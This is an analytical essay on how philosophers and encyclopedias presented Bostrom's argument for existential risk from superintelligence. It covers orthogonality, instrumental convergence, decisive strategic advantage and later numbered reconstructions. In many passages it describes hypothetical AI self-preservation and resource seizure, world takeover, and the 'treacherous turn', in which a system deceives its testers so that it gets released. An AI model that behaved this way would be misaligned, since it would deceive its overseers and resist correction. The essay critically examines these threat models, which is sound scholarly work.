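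Bostrom did not regard the orthogonality thesis as proved for systems that people could build. He told AI designers that it mattered to them mainly as a warning, since they will aim for a small set of goals and a system's high intelligence will not guarantee that it has them. This warning is much weaker than a claim that bad goals are likely.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

Bostrom's other thesis is a single long sentence, here in four consecutive parts from the 2012 article:

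- "Several instrumental values can be identified which are convergent in the sense that" – An instrumental value is something an agent wants as a means, as a cook wants a sharp knife.
- "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" – So far this is only about what would be useful.
- "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations" – Some goals and some situations may be exceptions.
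- "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents" – This is a prediction about behaviour.

In the book, Bostrom changed "many intelligent agents" to "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents", where "situated" is a reminder that an agent's circumstances matter. In both texts, the informal sentence just before the thesis makes a stronger claim, that "almost any" intelligent agent is likely to pursue some of these goals. Muehlhauser and Bostrom go further in a short article, *Why We Need Friendly AI*, where they write that a superintelligent machine with almost any final goal would want to take resources that people depend on.

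Bostrom discussed five convergent values and gave exceptions to them:

| Value | Why it helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | A copy with the same goal could do the work |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals) | A future self with other goals would stop pursuing the present one | A visible change of goals may win a partner's trust |
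| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | The agent can rely on expert advice |
| Technological perfection | Better tools get more from the same materials | The technology costs more than it returns |
| Resource acquisition | Matter and energy are useful for almost any project | Rivals already hold the resources |

The step marked by "implying" has a gap, because an agent won't necessarily pursue what would help it. Fluent Mandarin would help most people with a wide range of goals, yet most of those who lack it never take a lesson, because learning it takes years and they have better uses for the time. An agent is likely to pursue something helpful only if it notices that the thing would help, can get it without giving up too much, and has no stronger reason to leave it alone.

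Bostrom addressed the first of these conditions by noting that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognize what would help them. His argument that expansion is worth the resources it uses is strongest for a superintelligence without serious rivals. Such an agent could build one self-copying space probe and let its descendants gather the resources of other stars, so even a small benefit would justify the effort. He accepted that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents without such technology, and that competition between superintelligences raises strategic questions that nobody yet fully understands. He also allowed, in a footnote, that an agent might have a stronger reason to abstain, such as a final value that forbids some technologies. The thesis as written is therefore a claim about tendencies, and the philosopher David Thorstad later argued that the case for catastrophe needs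 a stronger claim.

A modest goal doesn't necessarily remove the tendency. In another footnote, Bostrom considers an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to keep checking that there really are 32. Each test is worth less than the one before, but an agent that maximizes expected utility will go on testing as long as no other action is worth more. The example depends on extra tests having no relevant downside. An agent that stopped once it was confident enough would leave the rest of the world's resources alone.

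### Decisive strategic advantage

Neither thesis covers how powerful a machine will be, and Bostrom says in the book that weak agents are easy to control and can do little damage. In an earlier chapter he therefore asks whether one project could pull far ahead of all the others. Such a project would have a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in technology and other respects was "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

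Whether one project will dominate depends largely on the takeoff, the period in which a system goes from roughly human to strongly superhuman intelligence. Bostrom compared possible takeoffs with six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union, including those for the atomic bomb and human spaceflight, in which the loser trailed by one month to five years. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else has begun. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together and none will dominate.

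Bostrom illustrated a medium takeoff with an example that lasts a year. After nine months, a system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three months later it reaches strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would finish three months before its nearest rival reached the nine-month point. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff possible, but less likely than a fast or medium one.

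A project might have such an advantage and not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to take over the world, although Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both recommended launching or at least threatening a first strike during those years. Bostrom listed what tends to restrain human organizations: diminishing returns from additional resources, rules and roles, uncertainty about how a coup will turn out, and conspirators' fear of each other. He argued that none of this need restrain an AI, which could be a single agent with a clearer view of the outcome and much easier means of winning. An AI might still be restrained, however, if its design included firm rules or limited ambitions.

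### From the theses to extinction

Bostrom combines the three ideas at the start of the book's eighth chapter, "Is the default outcome doom?" Suppose the first superintelligence belongs to a company that has given it a harmless-sounding goal, which in Bostrom's example is to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible.

The orthogonality thesis implies that people cannot assume the system will find its goal pointless and take up human welfare instead, however intelligent it becomes. The thesis makes the pi goal possible, and Bostrom argues separately that it is likely because simple goals are easier to install than good ones. A programmer can easily write code that counts digits of pi, but nobody knows how to write code that measures human flourishing, so a team in a hurry may choose something like pi. Bostrom called building the pi calculator "probably technically easier" in 2012 and "in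 fact technically a lot easier" in the book. He concludes that without a special effort the first superintelligence may well end up with such a goal.

The convergence thesis implies that the system has a reason to acquire more hardware and electricity, because both would help it produce more digits. It also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off or giving it other work. If it runs on one office server and can do little else, its best plan is probably to be useful and ask for a second server. As Bostrom pointed out in 2012, such a system might promote human welfare as long as that produced the most digits, but would act against people once it expected to produce more digits without them.

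A system with a decisive strategic advantage no longer needs permission or trade, so its best plan changes. People might still interfere with it, they are made of atoms it could use, and they depend on land and energy that could go to computers. Bostrom concludes that the outcome "could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct", even though nobody in the scenario, including the system, wanted to hurt anyone.

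Neither thesis implies serious danger without the rest of the argument. If only the orthogonality thesis were true, the system could pursue its odd goal using just the computer it was given. If only the convergence thesis were true, and high intelligence always brought benevolence, the system would gather resources and protect itself in order to help people. Even if both theses were true, the system would be only a nuisance until it was powerful enough to resist correction.

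Bostrom used what he called the treacherous turn to argue that we cannot make sure a system is friendly by testing it and releasing it only if it behaves well. A friendly system has a reason to pass the test, but so does a pi calculator intelligent enough to understand the test, because release would let it compute more digits.

Bostrom introduced the passage as the outline of an argument for fearing that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome", and admitted that it had loose ends. A project might prevent its machine from gaining a decisive advantage, or might give it goals whose pursuit also serves human values, and much of the rest of the book examines whether either would work. He marked three paragraphs "first", "second" and "third" but did not number any premises or give the conclusion a probability. The claim about easy goals is in the second paragraph, and the step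 from acquiring resources to human extinction comes after the third.

To write a numbered version of the argument, one has to decide whether these statements count as premises and how to interpret "may" and "could easily". If the premise is that the first superintelligence may have a random goal, the argument supports only the possibility of extinction. It would support a much stronger conclusion if the premise were that the superintelligence will have such a goal, but Bostrom did not say that. Other philosophers soon began to make these choices.

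## 2014 to 2021: the first encyclopedia and handbook accounts

Between 2014 and 2021, encyclopedias and handbooks began to explain to non-specialists why anyone would fear superintelligent machines. Most of these accounts did not state the premises of the argument themselves. Of the three online encyclopedia entries from these years, only one contains a numbered argument for the risk, a shortened version of Chalmers's argument, and its conclusion doesn't mention danger. The other two present the risk through quotations, examples and one-sentence summaries of Bostrom.

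### An account by two proponents

Bostrom wrote the earliest account with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI safe. *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) is the ethics chapter of the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*. It opens with a bank whose software turns down black mortgage applicants even though it has no information about their race. Superintelligence comes last, after sections on general-purpose AI and on whether machines could have moral status.

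In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), a draft of the chapter, Bostrom and Yudkowsky start their discussion of superintelligence from Good's intelligence explosion. They explain that people might start a similar cycle without AI, since anyone with a brain implant that raised their intelligence would soon think of designing a better one. Greater speed is another route to superintelligence. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, so physics seems to allow a brain that runs a million times faster than ours and does a year's thinking in 31 seconds.

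Bostrom and Yudkowsky then describe the stakes, which range from human extinction to quick solutions for problems that have defeated us. They don't argue step by step from superintelligence to extinction, and they name neither the orthogonality thesis nor the instrumental convergence thesis. This is partly because they drafted the chapter before Bostrom published both theses in 2012. But the printed chapter's reference list still omits his 2012 article, as well as Chalmers's paper. The chapter recommends Bostrom's new book, *Superintelligence*, for further reading.

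The draft contains some of the reasoning behind the theses but describes it differently. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that "artificial intelligence" covers a vast range of possible designs, so asking whether AIs will be good or evil is like choosing the premise of a film. The sensible reply is to ask which design is meant. In a second passage, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he knows that he would then probably kill people and he doesn't want to. Bostrom and Yudkowsky infer, citing Omohundro, that most minds able to modify themselves will keep the goals they have. Keeping one's goals is one of the five convergent values that Bostrom later listed. Here, as in his 2003 paper, it is mostly good news, since a good initial design can have lasting effects. The discussion doesn't mention resource acquisition, the value that leads to most of the harm in his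 book.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky worry mainly about how to build a machine that becomes more ethical than the people who made it. If Archimedes had built a durable artificial mind with the moral code of ancient Greece and perfectly stable goals, it would have gone on accepting slavery. People today probably have moral blind spots too. Random changes to a machine's values wouldn't help, because most of them would be foolish. Building a machine that improves morally is harder than keeping one from seizing resources. It is also an odd problem to put first, because it matters only if designers can already give a machine roughly the values they intend. A reader who wanted to test the case for catastrophe would have found very few of its premises stated in the handbook.

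### The "Good-Chalmers argument"

Selmer Bringsjord, one of the outright sceptics in the 2012 symposium on Chalmers's paper, wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) with Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu. In its last section, on the future, they define the singularity as the point at which artificial intelligence exceeds human intelligence, after which machines "immediately" begin to make themselves rapidly smarter. They identify two main arguments for expecting it. One extrapolates from the growth of computing power, as the roboticist Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil did. They credit the other to Good and reproduce it in a form they say Chalmers tidied up and affirmed, calling it the Good-Chalmers argument.

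In the table, HI stands for human intelligence, and the last column gives the qualifications that Chalmers attached to each line.

| Line | Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | Qualification in Chalmers |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | "There will be AI (created by HI and such that AI = HI)" | before long, absent defeaters |
| Premise 2 | "If there is AI, there will be AI+ (created by AI)" | soon after, absent defeaters |
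| Premise 3 | "If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (created by AI+)" | soon after, absent defeaters |
| Conclusion | "There will be AI++ (= S will occur)" | before too long, absent defeaters |

Without the words "absent defeaters", the argument is much easier to refute. If a nuclear war ended civilization next year, before anyone had built human-level AI, premise 1 in the encyclopedia would be false, but the war would not refute Chalmers's premise because it counts as a defeater.

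Omitting the dates, by contrast, weakens the conclusion. In the encyclopedia's version, premise 1 is true even if human-level AI takes ten thousand years, whereas Chalmers put superintelligence within centuries. Yet Bringsjord and Govindarajulu equate this undated conclusion with the singularity, which they define as involving rapid improvement. None of the premises requires any of the steps to be rapid.

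They also added the phrases about who creates what. The addition is harmless in premise 1, and in premise 3 it fits Chalmers's picture of a line of machines that each design the next. But it changes the argument in premise 2. Chalmers relied there on people improving the method that produced the first AI, so human engineers might well build the first AI+ themselves. The encyclopedia's version requires the human-level AI to build it. Someone who thinks such an AI would be a mediocre engineer can reject the encyclopedia's premise 2 and still accept Chalmers's.

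Bringsjord and Govindarajulu consider the argument valid but decline to say whether its premises are true, which they say is far beyond the scope of an entry. They object that neither Good nor Chalmers gives a rigorous account of how one class of machines could create a more powerful class. They call it well known that a computing machine at one level can't create a machine at a higher level. Their example is a linear-bounded automaton, an idealized computer whose memory is limited in proportion to the length of its input. It can't create a Turing machine, whose memory has no limit.

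This is close to the objection that Bringsjord had made in the symposium. Chalmers had answered it in 2012, chiefly by denying that a superintelligence would need to belong to a higher class than we do. He also replied that the mathematical result covers only what a machine can "create" from its own resources and its digital inputs and outputs. A machine that could also observe and manipulate physical processes might direct the assembly of a device more powerful than any ordinary computer, if such devices are physically possible.

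The entry's bibliography includes Chalmers's original paper but neither Bringsjord's commentary nor the reply. Readers therefore see one side of a published dispute presented as a well-known mathematical fact, with no indication that the other side had answered it six years earlier. On this point the entry falls short of the encyclopedia's own standard of neutrality.

The entry's view of AI itself is also out of date. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu suggested that we may already know that progress will be much slower than most people expect. They reported that no computer could hold a meaningful debate with a sharp toddler, and that the field had produced nothing to indicate that general intelligence would ever come. They gave an example of what defeated IBM's Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*: if you start with four foos and five bars, and then get three bazes that happen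 to be foos, how many foos do you have? Any ordinary chatbot now answers "seven" at once and can explain why the bars don't matter. AI has advanced far faster than they expected. This removes their main reason for doubting premise 1 but doesn't settle premise 3, which depends on how much each gain in intelligence helps with the next.

### Bostrom as a "doomsayer"

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu remark that the Good-Chalmers argument has a "clinical air", because it leaves open whether superintelligent machines would be kind or malicious. For the pessimistic view, they turn first to the computer scientist Bill Joy, whose article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) they treat as the classic statement. Joy drew on an argument by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, that if machines do all the work, either people will let the machines make the decisions too, until they can no longer do without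 them, or a small elite will keep control and come to see everyone else as unnecessary. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu think this reasoning is probably invalid and expect many readers to find it amateurish. They then turn to Bostrom for a professional philosopher's argument.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu had introduced his case some paragraphs earlier as a "doomsayer argument" that seems to presuppose the singularity. Now they quote the lines where he combines his claims about goals and resources and concludes that humanity could easily die out. They don't name either claim or explain why anyone should believe it. They comment only that the most vulnerable premise is the arrival of a superintelligence, and that the Good-Chalmers argument might give it some support.

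This joins two separate reconstructions into one longer argument, using Chalmers for the arrival of superintelligence and Bostrom for its danger. The combination is natural, and each half needs something like the other. But "presuppose" is only partly right. The quoted passage concerns what a superintelligence would do if someone built one, so a person who thinks nobody ever will can accept all of it. The arrival of superintelligence is not clearly the weakest point, because someone certain it would arrive next year could still doubt that it would have a dangerous goal or be strong enough to overcome everybody else. "Doomsayer" also suggests a prediction of doom, but Bostrom was describing what "could easily" happen.

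John Searle is the only critic of Bostrom whom Bringsjord and Govindarajulu discuss at any length. He is best known for his Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding a word. Searle reviewed Bostrom's book in 2014 and thought it fundamentally mistaken. He argued that a malicious machine would have to be conscious, and that since machines aren't conscious, there is nothing to fear. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu reply that most AI engineers are content to build machines that turn what they sense into suitable actions, whether or not the machines really want anything. A machine could kill people without being conscious, just as a computer can beat a person at chess without being conscious.

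That answer is correct, but a shorter one is that Bostrom's argument doesn't require malice, real or simulated. A machine could cover farmland with computers to calculate pi without any ill will toward the farmers. The authors may have missed this because they had misdescribed the danger themselves in an earlier section of the entry, where they write that certain thinkers are warning about "conscious, malevolent machines". They also predict there that many people, from philosophers to policy-makers, will take up Searle's reason for not worrying. Someone who reads only that section will think Searle has a promising reply, because the entry doesn't explain what is wrong with it until the last section.

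### Kurzweil, then Chalmers, then Bostrom

Vincent Müller's entry on the ethics of AI and robotics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy published in April 2020, has ten main themes. The singularity comes last, after subjects such as privacy, bias, employment and autonomous weapons. Müller wrote in his introduction that an article of this kind should analyse the issues and "deflate the non-issues". He also warned that the field was very young and had no authoritative overviews, so he would have to propose a structure where little existed. Newcomers were therefore likely to adopt his way of organising the arguments as well as the arguments themselves.

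Müller quotes Good's paragraph in full, including the proviso about docility. He then presents Kurzweil's "optimistic argument from acceleration to singularity". Computing power has doubled about every two years since 1970, and Kurzweil predicted that supercomputers would match the capacity of the brain by 2010, that people could upload their minds by 2030, and that the singularity would follow by 2045. Müller sees obvious weaknesses in equating intelligence with processing power, but he thinks Kurzweil is right that people underestimate exponential growth. To test this, he asks how far you would get in 30 steps if the first were one metre long and each later step were twice as long as the one before. In the first version of the entry, he answered that you would reach the Moon. He corrected this underestimate in a later version to almost three times that distance.

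Müller then gives Chalmers one sentence, calling his argument a common version of "this argument" that deals with intelligence instead of raw computing power. He next names Bostrom as the person who explains what would happen after the singularity and what the risks are. Müller states none of Chalmers's premises, and discussing him after Kurzweil makes him look like someone who refined Kurzweil's argument. Chalmers credited the basic argument to Good, and he thought hardware trends were a poor guide for the step to human-level AI. A reader who distrusts Kurzweil's curves could easily think the same doubts are enough to reject Chalmers's argument.

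Two of the definitions also shorten the argument. Müller counts a system as superintelligent once it surpasses the human level, which Chalmers called AI+, so the argument no longer has a separate step from AI+ to AI++. Müller also follows Kurzweil in describing the singularity as the point from which the development of AI is "out of human control", so the definition includes the loss of control that Chalmers left open.

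Among the criticisms of the "singularity narrative", Müller lists the possibility that the singularity won't happen because of contingent events, "including people actively preventing it". This reads like an objection to Chalmers, but Chalmers had allowed for such defeaters from the start.

### "Entirely independent dimensions"

Müller states precisely what an argument from superintelligence to danger must assume at this point, namely that "superintelligence does not imply benevolence". In his next sentence, he attributes a much stronger claim to arguments for risk, that "rationality and morality are entirely independent dimensions". He adds that people sometimes defend this claim under the name of the orthogonality thesis, and cites Bostrom's article, Bostrom's book and Armstrong's paper.

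"Rationality" is a significant change from Bostrom's "intelligence", by which he meant only skill at prediction and planning. "Entirely" removes the exceptions that Bostrom and Armstrong had made. Armstrong is an awkward source for a version without exceptions, because he had conceded that the literal thesis is false.

Müller's paraphrase makes it hard to tell which Kantians disagree with Bostrom. Müller contrasts the assumption with a Kantian tradition in which greater rationality or intelligence brings a better grasp of morality and a better ability to act on it. A Kantian who holds this view only about rationality must reject Müller's wording but can accept Bostrom's. A Kantian who also holds it about planning skill disagrees with Bostrom too.

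Refuting the stronger claim would also leave the modest assumption in Müller's previous sentence intact. If more intelligent agents were somewhat more likely to be kind, rationality and morality would not be entirely independent, but a particular superintelligence could still have a terrible goal.

Müller's account leaves out the instrumental convergence thesis. He writes that superintelligent systems may well have preferences that conflict with human existence and may decide to end it, and that their intelligence will give them the power to do so. He adds in brackets that they might also end it because they don't really care. Bostrom treats this last possibility as the main one, since his machine destroys people as a side effect of collecting resources. Müller mentions Bostrom's paperclip maximiser and Omohundro's chess program a little later, but he groups them with King Midas as examples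 of wishes with unforeseen results. Used this way, they show that a goal can be badly chosen, rather than that machines with very different goals would seek the same resources. Müller also moves quickly from intelligence to power, whereas Bostrom had spent a chapter on how fast a leading project might pull ahead of its rivals.

Müller's own main criticism is that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to treat intelligence as a single quantity, so that for any two agents, either one is more intelligent or they are equal. If one person is better at mathematics and another at persuasion, there may be no answer to which is more intelligent. The objection works well against Kurzweil, who measures progress by a single number. It is weaker against Bostrom, because a machine that beats us in virtually every domain is ahead of us on any reasonable way of combining them, and Bostrom's definition doesn't require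 ranking everyone else. Müller adds that, despite some efforts, nobody has examined the assumptions of the narrative in detail. But Chalmers had already rebuilt the argument without any general measure of intelligence, in a paper that Müller cites, and 26 commentaries had followed.

Müller also reports harsher critics, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who consider the singularity a myth. Many people who work in AI assume that their research isn't heading there, and Müller thinks they may have good reasons or may be afraid of bad publicity. He notes that talk of omniscient machines and of immortality through uploading has clear religious undertones. He still concludes that even people who think a singularity very unlikely should discuss it, because they might be wrong and the possible harm is so great. This argument is much more modest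 than Bostrom's case and much harder to attack, since it requires only some small chance that the danger is real. Müller also observes that writers on existential risk seldom connect their work to the general ethics of risk, which deals with when a chance is small enough to ignore.

### A shorter version and two Oxford volumes

Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) condenses his encyclopedia entry into a chapter of about twenty pages for the *Routledge Social Science Handbook of AI*, edited by the sociologist Anthony Elliott. Müller states in a footnote that the chapter is based on the entry. He repeats the sentence about entirely independent dimensions word for word but now cites only Bostrom's book for it, so a reader checking the claim would no longer come across Armstrong's concession.

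Müller cut Chalmers's sentence and now cites him for the statement that superintelligent systems would quickly improve themselves or develop even more intelligent ones. This is one step of Chalmers's argument, without the other steps or the argument's conditions. Müller also cut the paperclip maximiser and the chess program but kept King Midas. In the criticism about measuring intelligence, the manuscript has "well-ordered" where the encyclopedia has "totally-ordered". The terms differ mathematically because in a well-ordered set every group, even an infinite one, must have a lowest member, but nothing in Bostrom's book depends on this.

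An encyclopedia of philosophy and a handbook of social science contain the same summary of the orthogonality thesis, by the same author and from the same month. Neither is independent confirmation of the other, though a reader who found both might reasonably think so.

Oxford University Press published two large volumes on AI ethics in 2020. Markus Dubber, Frank Pasquale and Sunit Das edited *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, which soon became a standard introduction, even among people mainly interested in existential risk. The EA Forum's *AI ethics*, a short guide on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, recommends only three works: this handbook, the Cambridge chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and Müller's encyclopedia entry. Neither the chapter nor the entry contains a numbered argument for existential risk.

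The philosopher S. Matthew Liao edited the other volume, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. He devoted a whole part of the book to superintelligence, much of it written by people who take the danger seriously. Yudkowsky and three colleagues wrote about alignment for advanced machine learning systems, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell also contributed a chapter. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, call superintelligence a "speculative prospect" and ask what policymakers should give extra weight to if it arrives. Because they only suppose that it will arrive, they don't need to show that it will. That is a reasonable way to write about policy, since governments prepare for floods without first proving that there will be one. But it meant that Bostrom, writing for an Oxford collection six years after his book, was not restating the book's argument.

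Symons (2025), in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, regards Liao's collection as a landmark but finds that it lacks engagement with the broader social effects of AI. Work since then, he says, has mostly dealt with fairness, algorithmic bias, privacy and the ways AI affects dealings between people. The criticism is a little harsh, since the book has chapters on mass unemployment, autonomous weapons and artificial lovers. It does highlight how differently Liao's collection and Müller divided up the subject in the same year. Only one of Müller's ten themes was the singularity, and the others included privacy and the opacity of AI systems.

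### Good, paperclips and Russell's principles

John-Stewart Gordon and Sven Nyholm wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and acknowledge Müller's entry as an excellent introduction with a similar list of topics. Their opening paragraph sorts the issues by date and places the singularity in the long term, "starting with the 2100s", together with mass unemployment and space colonization. They give no source for this date, and Kurzweil, whom they cite, expected the singularity more than half a century earlier.

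Gordon and Nyholm introduce the idea of an intelligence explosion with Good's paragraph, as Müller did, but they end the quotation where Good says that people need never invent anything else. They omit, without an ellipsis, the rest of his sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it. Those are the only words in the passage about control, and without them Good sounds as if he has found the answer to every problem. Gordon and Nyholm then refer to an explosion of "self-replicating" machines, but Good described machines that design better machines, and a machine that only copied itself would never become more intelligent.

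Chalmers appears only as a name in brackets after the word "singularity". Kurzweil and Russell represent the two routes to superintelligence. Kurzweil expects it to come from better hardware, while Russell thinks it will take conceptual breakthroughs in areas such as language, common sense and learning.

Gordon and Nyholm take their account of the danger from Bostrom. They say he understands superintelligence as a maximally powerful capacity to achieve whatever aims a system has. In their summary, a machine that aims to make paperclips might remove human beings to make more room for paperclips, so it is vital to give such machines the right goals. "Maximally" overstates Bostrom's definition, which requires only that a system greatly exceed human performance. The summary is otherwise brief and fair. It doesn't name the orthogonality thesis, but "whatever aims" captures the point of the thesis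 better than Müller's paraphrase does.

The paperclip example has to illustrate both theses. Readers can easily see from it that an intelligent machine might want something pointless, but it is harder to see that the machine would behave in much the same way if it wanted to prove theorems or cure a disease. Someone who knows only this example may conclude that the danger lies in one silly goal and that a sensible engineer would simply choose another. Gordon and Nyholm add to the confusion earlier in the entry, where they list Bostrom among those who warn that machines might "turn against their creators". The paperclip machine does what its makers told it to do rather than turning against them.

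Gordon and Nyholm move directly from the danger to a remedy, Russell's three principles for the design of AI. A machine should have no objective except to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should learn about them mainly from how people behave. The uncertainty is important because a machine that is sure of its goal has a reason to resist being switched off, while one that is unsure can treat the attempt as evidence that it has misunderstood what people want. Gordon and Nyholm don't explain this, and suggest instead that the principles might serve as an update of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. They then discuss whose preferences the machine should satisfy when reasonable people disagree, a question from the philosopher Iason Gabriel that matters to someone who already accepts the importance of alignment.

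Gordon and Nyholm were willing to use numbered premises. In the section before the one on the singularity, they set out a Kantian argument that sufficiently autonomous machines would be persons, with three main steps and several smaller ones, and then answer an objection to it. The singularity section also has a numbered list, but its items are Russell's principles for building a safe machine, and readers must infer from them why an ordinary one would be dangerous.

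## 2015 to 2022: other philosophers number Bostrom's argument

Between 2015 and 2022, two journal articles and a handbook chapter reduced Bostrom's case to a few premises, showing readers which claims they would have to deny to resist his conclusion. None of the encyclopedia entries showed this. Bostrom had left open which of his statements were premises and how strongly to take phrases like "could easily", and the three works settled these questions differently.

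John Danaher had tried something similar on his blog in 2012, in *The Singularity - Overview and Framework*. He admired Chalmers's paper but thought it didn't make clear why superintelligence might threaten humanity's existence. He proposed three theses that together amount to a prediction of disaster: there will be an intelligence explosion, any AI above the human level is highly likely to be unfriendly, and nobody can avoid creating an unfriendly one. Danaher also rejected a popular argument for unfriendliness, that most possible minds have values opposed to ours and so an AI probably will too, because it assumes every possible mind is equally likely to come into existence, when engineers don't pick minds at random.

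### Danaher's three premises

By 2015 the claim that unfriendliness is highly likely had gone. In *Minds and Machines*, Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, ascribed a "three-premised argument" to Bostrom. He wrote it out as a paragraph, but as a list it runs:

1. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage over every other intelligence.
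2. Almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal.
3. A superintelligence is likely to converge on instrumental goals that harm human interests, such as acquiring resources.
4. So the outcome could easily be human extinction.

For the last line he quoted Bostrom, including the reminder that people are made of useful resources and depend on others.

The argument isn't valid as it stands, because of the word "easily". Premise 2 shows only that high intelligence is compatible with a dangerous goal. Owning a lottery ticket is compatible with winning the jackpot, but that doesn't mean the owner could easily win. Danaher left out Bostrom's separate reason for "easily", which was that simple, pointless goals are easier to install than good ones. Without that reason, the premises support at most the claim that extinction could happen.

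His target was the treacherous turn, Bostrom's reply to people who propose to test a machine and release it only if it behaves well. He wasn't trying to test the premises, though he thought some criticisms of them plausible. In a footnote he expressed sympathy for the view that a more intelligent agent is more likely to discover moral truths, if there are any, and act on them.

Danaher compared this reply to sceptical theism, a defence of belief in God. Some atheists argue that when a deer dies slowly and unseen in a forest fire, its suffering seems to serve no purpose, so it probably serves none, and a good God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists answer that people understand too little to conclude that suffering is pointless just because it seems pointless. Critics object that someone who accepted this answer and found a bleeding child tied to a tree would have no idea whether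 to help, since the suffering might serve some greater good.

On this comparison, Bostrom denies that we can infer that an AI is safe from the fact that it seems safe, and his argument has a similar drawback. If a machine can hide its intelligence, then for all anyone knows IBM's Watson is already superintelligent and waiting for its chance. Danaher offered two ways to respond. One is to reject the reasoning because it relies on an "absurdly low modal standard", which gives great practical weight to bare possibilities. The other is to accept it and stop AI research altogether, which goes well beyond what Bostrom recommended.

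He also likened the treacherous turn to David Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. That comparison is unfair, because an unfriendly machine that understands a test has a reason to pass it, while the sun has no reason to look reliable. The more often unfriendly machines would pass a test, the less a pass shows. Suppose one machine in five is unfriendly and every friendly machine passes. If unfriendly machines pass one time in ten, a machine that has passed has only about a 2 per cent chance of being unfriendly. If they always pass, the chance stays at 20 per cent. People can therefore take Bostrom's point seriously without suspecting Watson, since testing can reveal a lot about a simple system even if it reveals very little about one that understands the test.

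### The control problem argument

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) is a more detailed version, written for the *Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics*. The printed handbook followed in 2024, and a library catalogue lists the chapter under Harris and Vold, so citations may put either name first. Vold and Harris say the argument's structure is "rarely, if ever" laid out explicitly, even in the books by Bostrom and Stuart Russell, and that Chalmers and Danaher came closest. This is generous to Chalmers, whose premises don't get as far as any danger. Outside academic publishing, a forum post called *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* also lists premises for Bostrom's core argument.

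In slightly shortened form, with P for premises and C for conclusions, their argument is:

- P1. It is possible to build an AI with a decisive strategic advantage over all other intelligence.
- P2. If an AI has such an advantage over human intelligence, we may be unable to control it.
- C1. So it is possible to build an AI that we cannot control.
- P3. An AI's intelligent capacities are logically independent of its goals.
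- C2. So it is possible to build an AI that we cannot control and whose goals conflict with human values.
- P4. AI systems are likely to converge on instrumental goals that are inimical to human interests.
- C3. So it is possible to build an AI that poses an existential threat to humanity.

C1 follows if "may" in P2 means that losing control is possible. If it means only that nobody knows whether we could keep control, C1 doesn't follow, since people can be unsure about something that is in fact impossible.

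The step to C2 has a larger gap. Two things can each be possible without being possible together. A traveller can spend Monday night in Paris or in Rome, for example, but not in both. Vold and Harris rely on P3 to close the gap, since if goals don't depend on capacities, the capacities that make a system uncontrollable can go with bad goals. But P3 is only about logical possibility, which isn't enough to establish C2's claim about what people can build. A faster-than-light spaceship involves no logical contradiction, but that doesn't show that anyone can build one. To reach C2, a defender has to add something like Armstrong's argument that designers could give a highly intelligent system many different goals.

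P4 also needs repair. It covers all AI systems, including those with good goals. Read literally, it would make C2 unnecessary, because any uncontrollable AI would be likely to harm people. Vold and Harris can't mean this, since they expect alignment to prevent what P4 describes. P4 should therefore be limited to misaligned systems. C3 also requires the harm to be large enough to threaten humanity, but a machine could act against human interests by taking over just one town's water supply. A sympathetic reader can fill these gaps only by adding premises that critics could dispute.

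Vold and Harris also change the meaning of "decisive strategic advantage". Bostrom meant a lead big enough for world domination, but they say in a footnote that they mean ability well above the human level in some relevant domains. This makes P1 much easier to accept and P2 harder, because a program can be far better than any person at a task and still have an off switch. To support P2, they point to AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves its engineers had not foreseen and struggled to interpret. But nobody lost control of AlphaGo, so its surprising moves are weak evidence for P2.

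They don't think P1 requires an intelligence explosion, but they defend the possibility of one. They answer the objection that a machine able to improve itself might not do so by arguing that self-improvement is a convergent instrumental goal. The convergence thesis therefore supports both P4 and one route to P1, so refuting it would weaken the argument in two places.

### What a possible disaster shows about risk

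C3 is a claim about what is possible, so it doesn't show how great the risk from AI is. Estimating that risk would require knowing how likely people are to build such a system and how often such systems would cause a catastrophe. P4 includes the word "likely", but C3 is still not a claim about likelihood, because the earlier steps concern only what is possible.

The conclusion is still useful against the view that catastrophe is impossible, for instance because every intelligent machine would be kind. Vold and Harris said they would not assign probabilities, but then called the danger a "(very) low probability risk". Their premises don't support that estimate any better than a high one.

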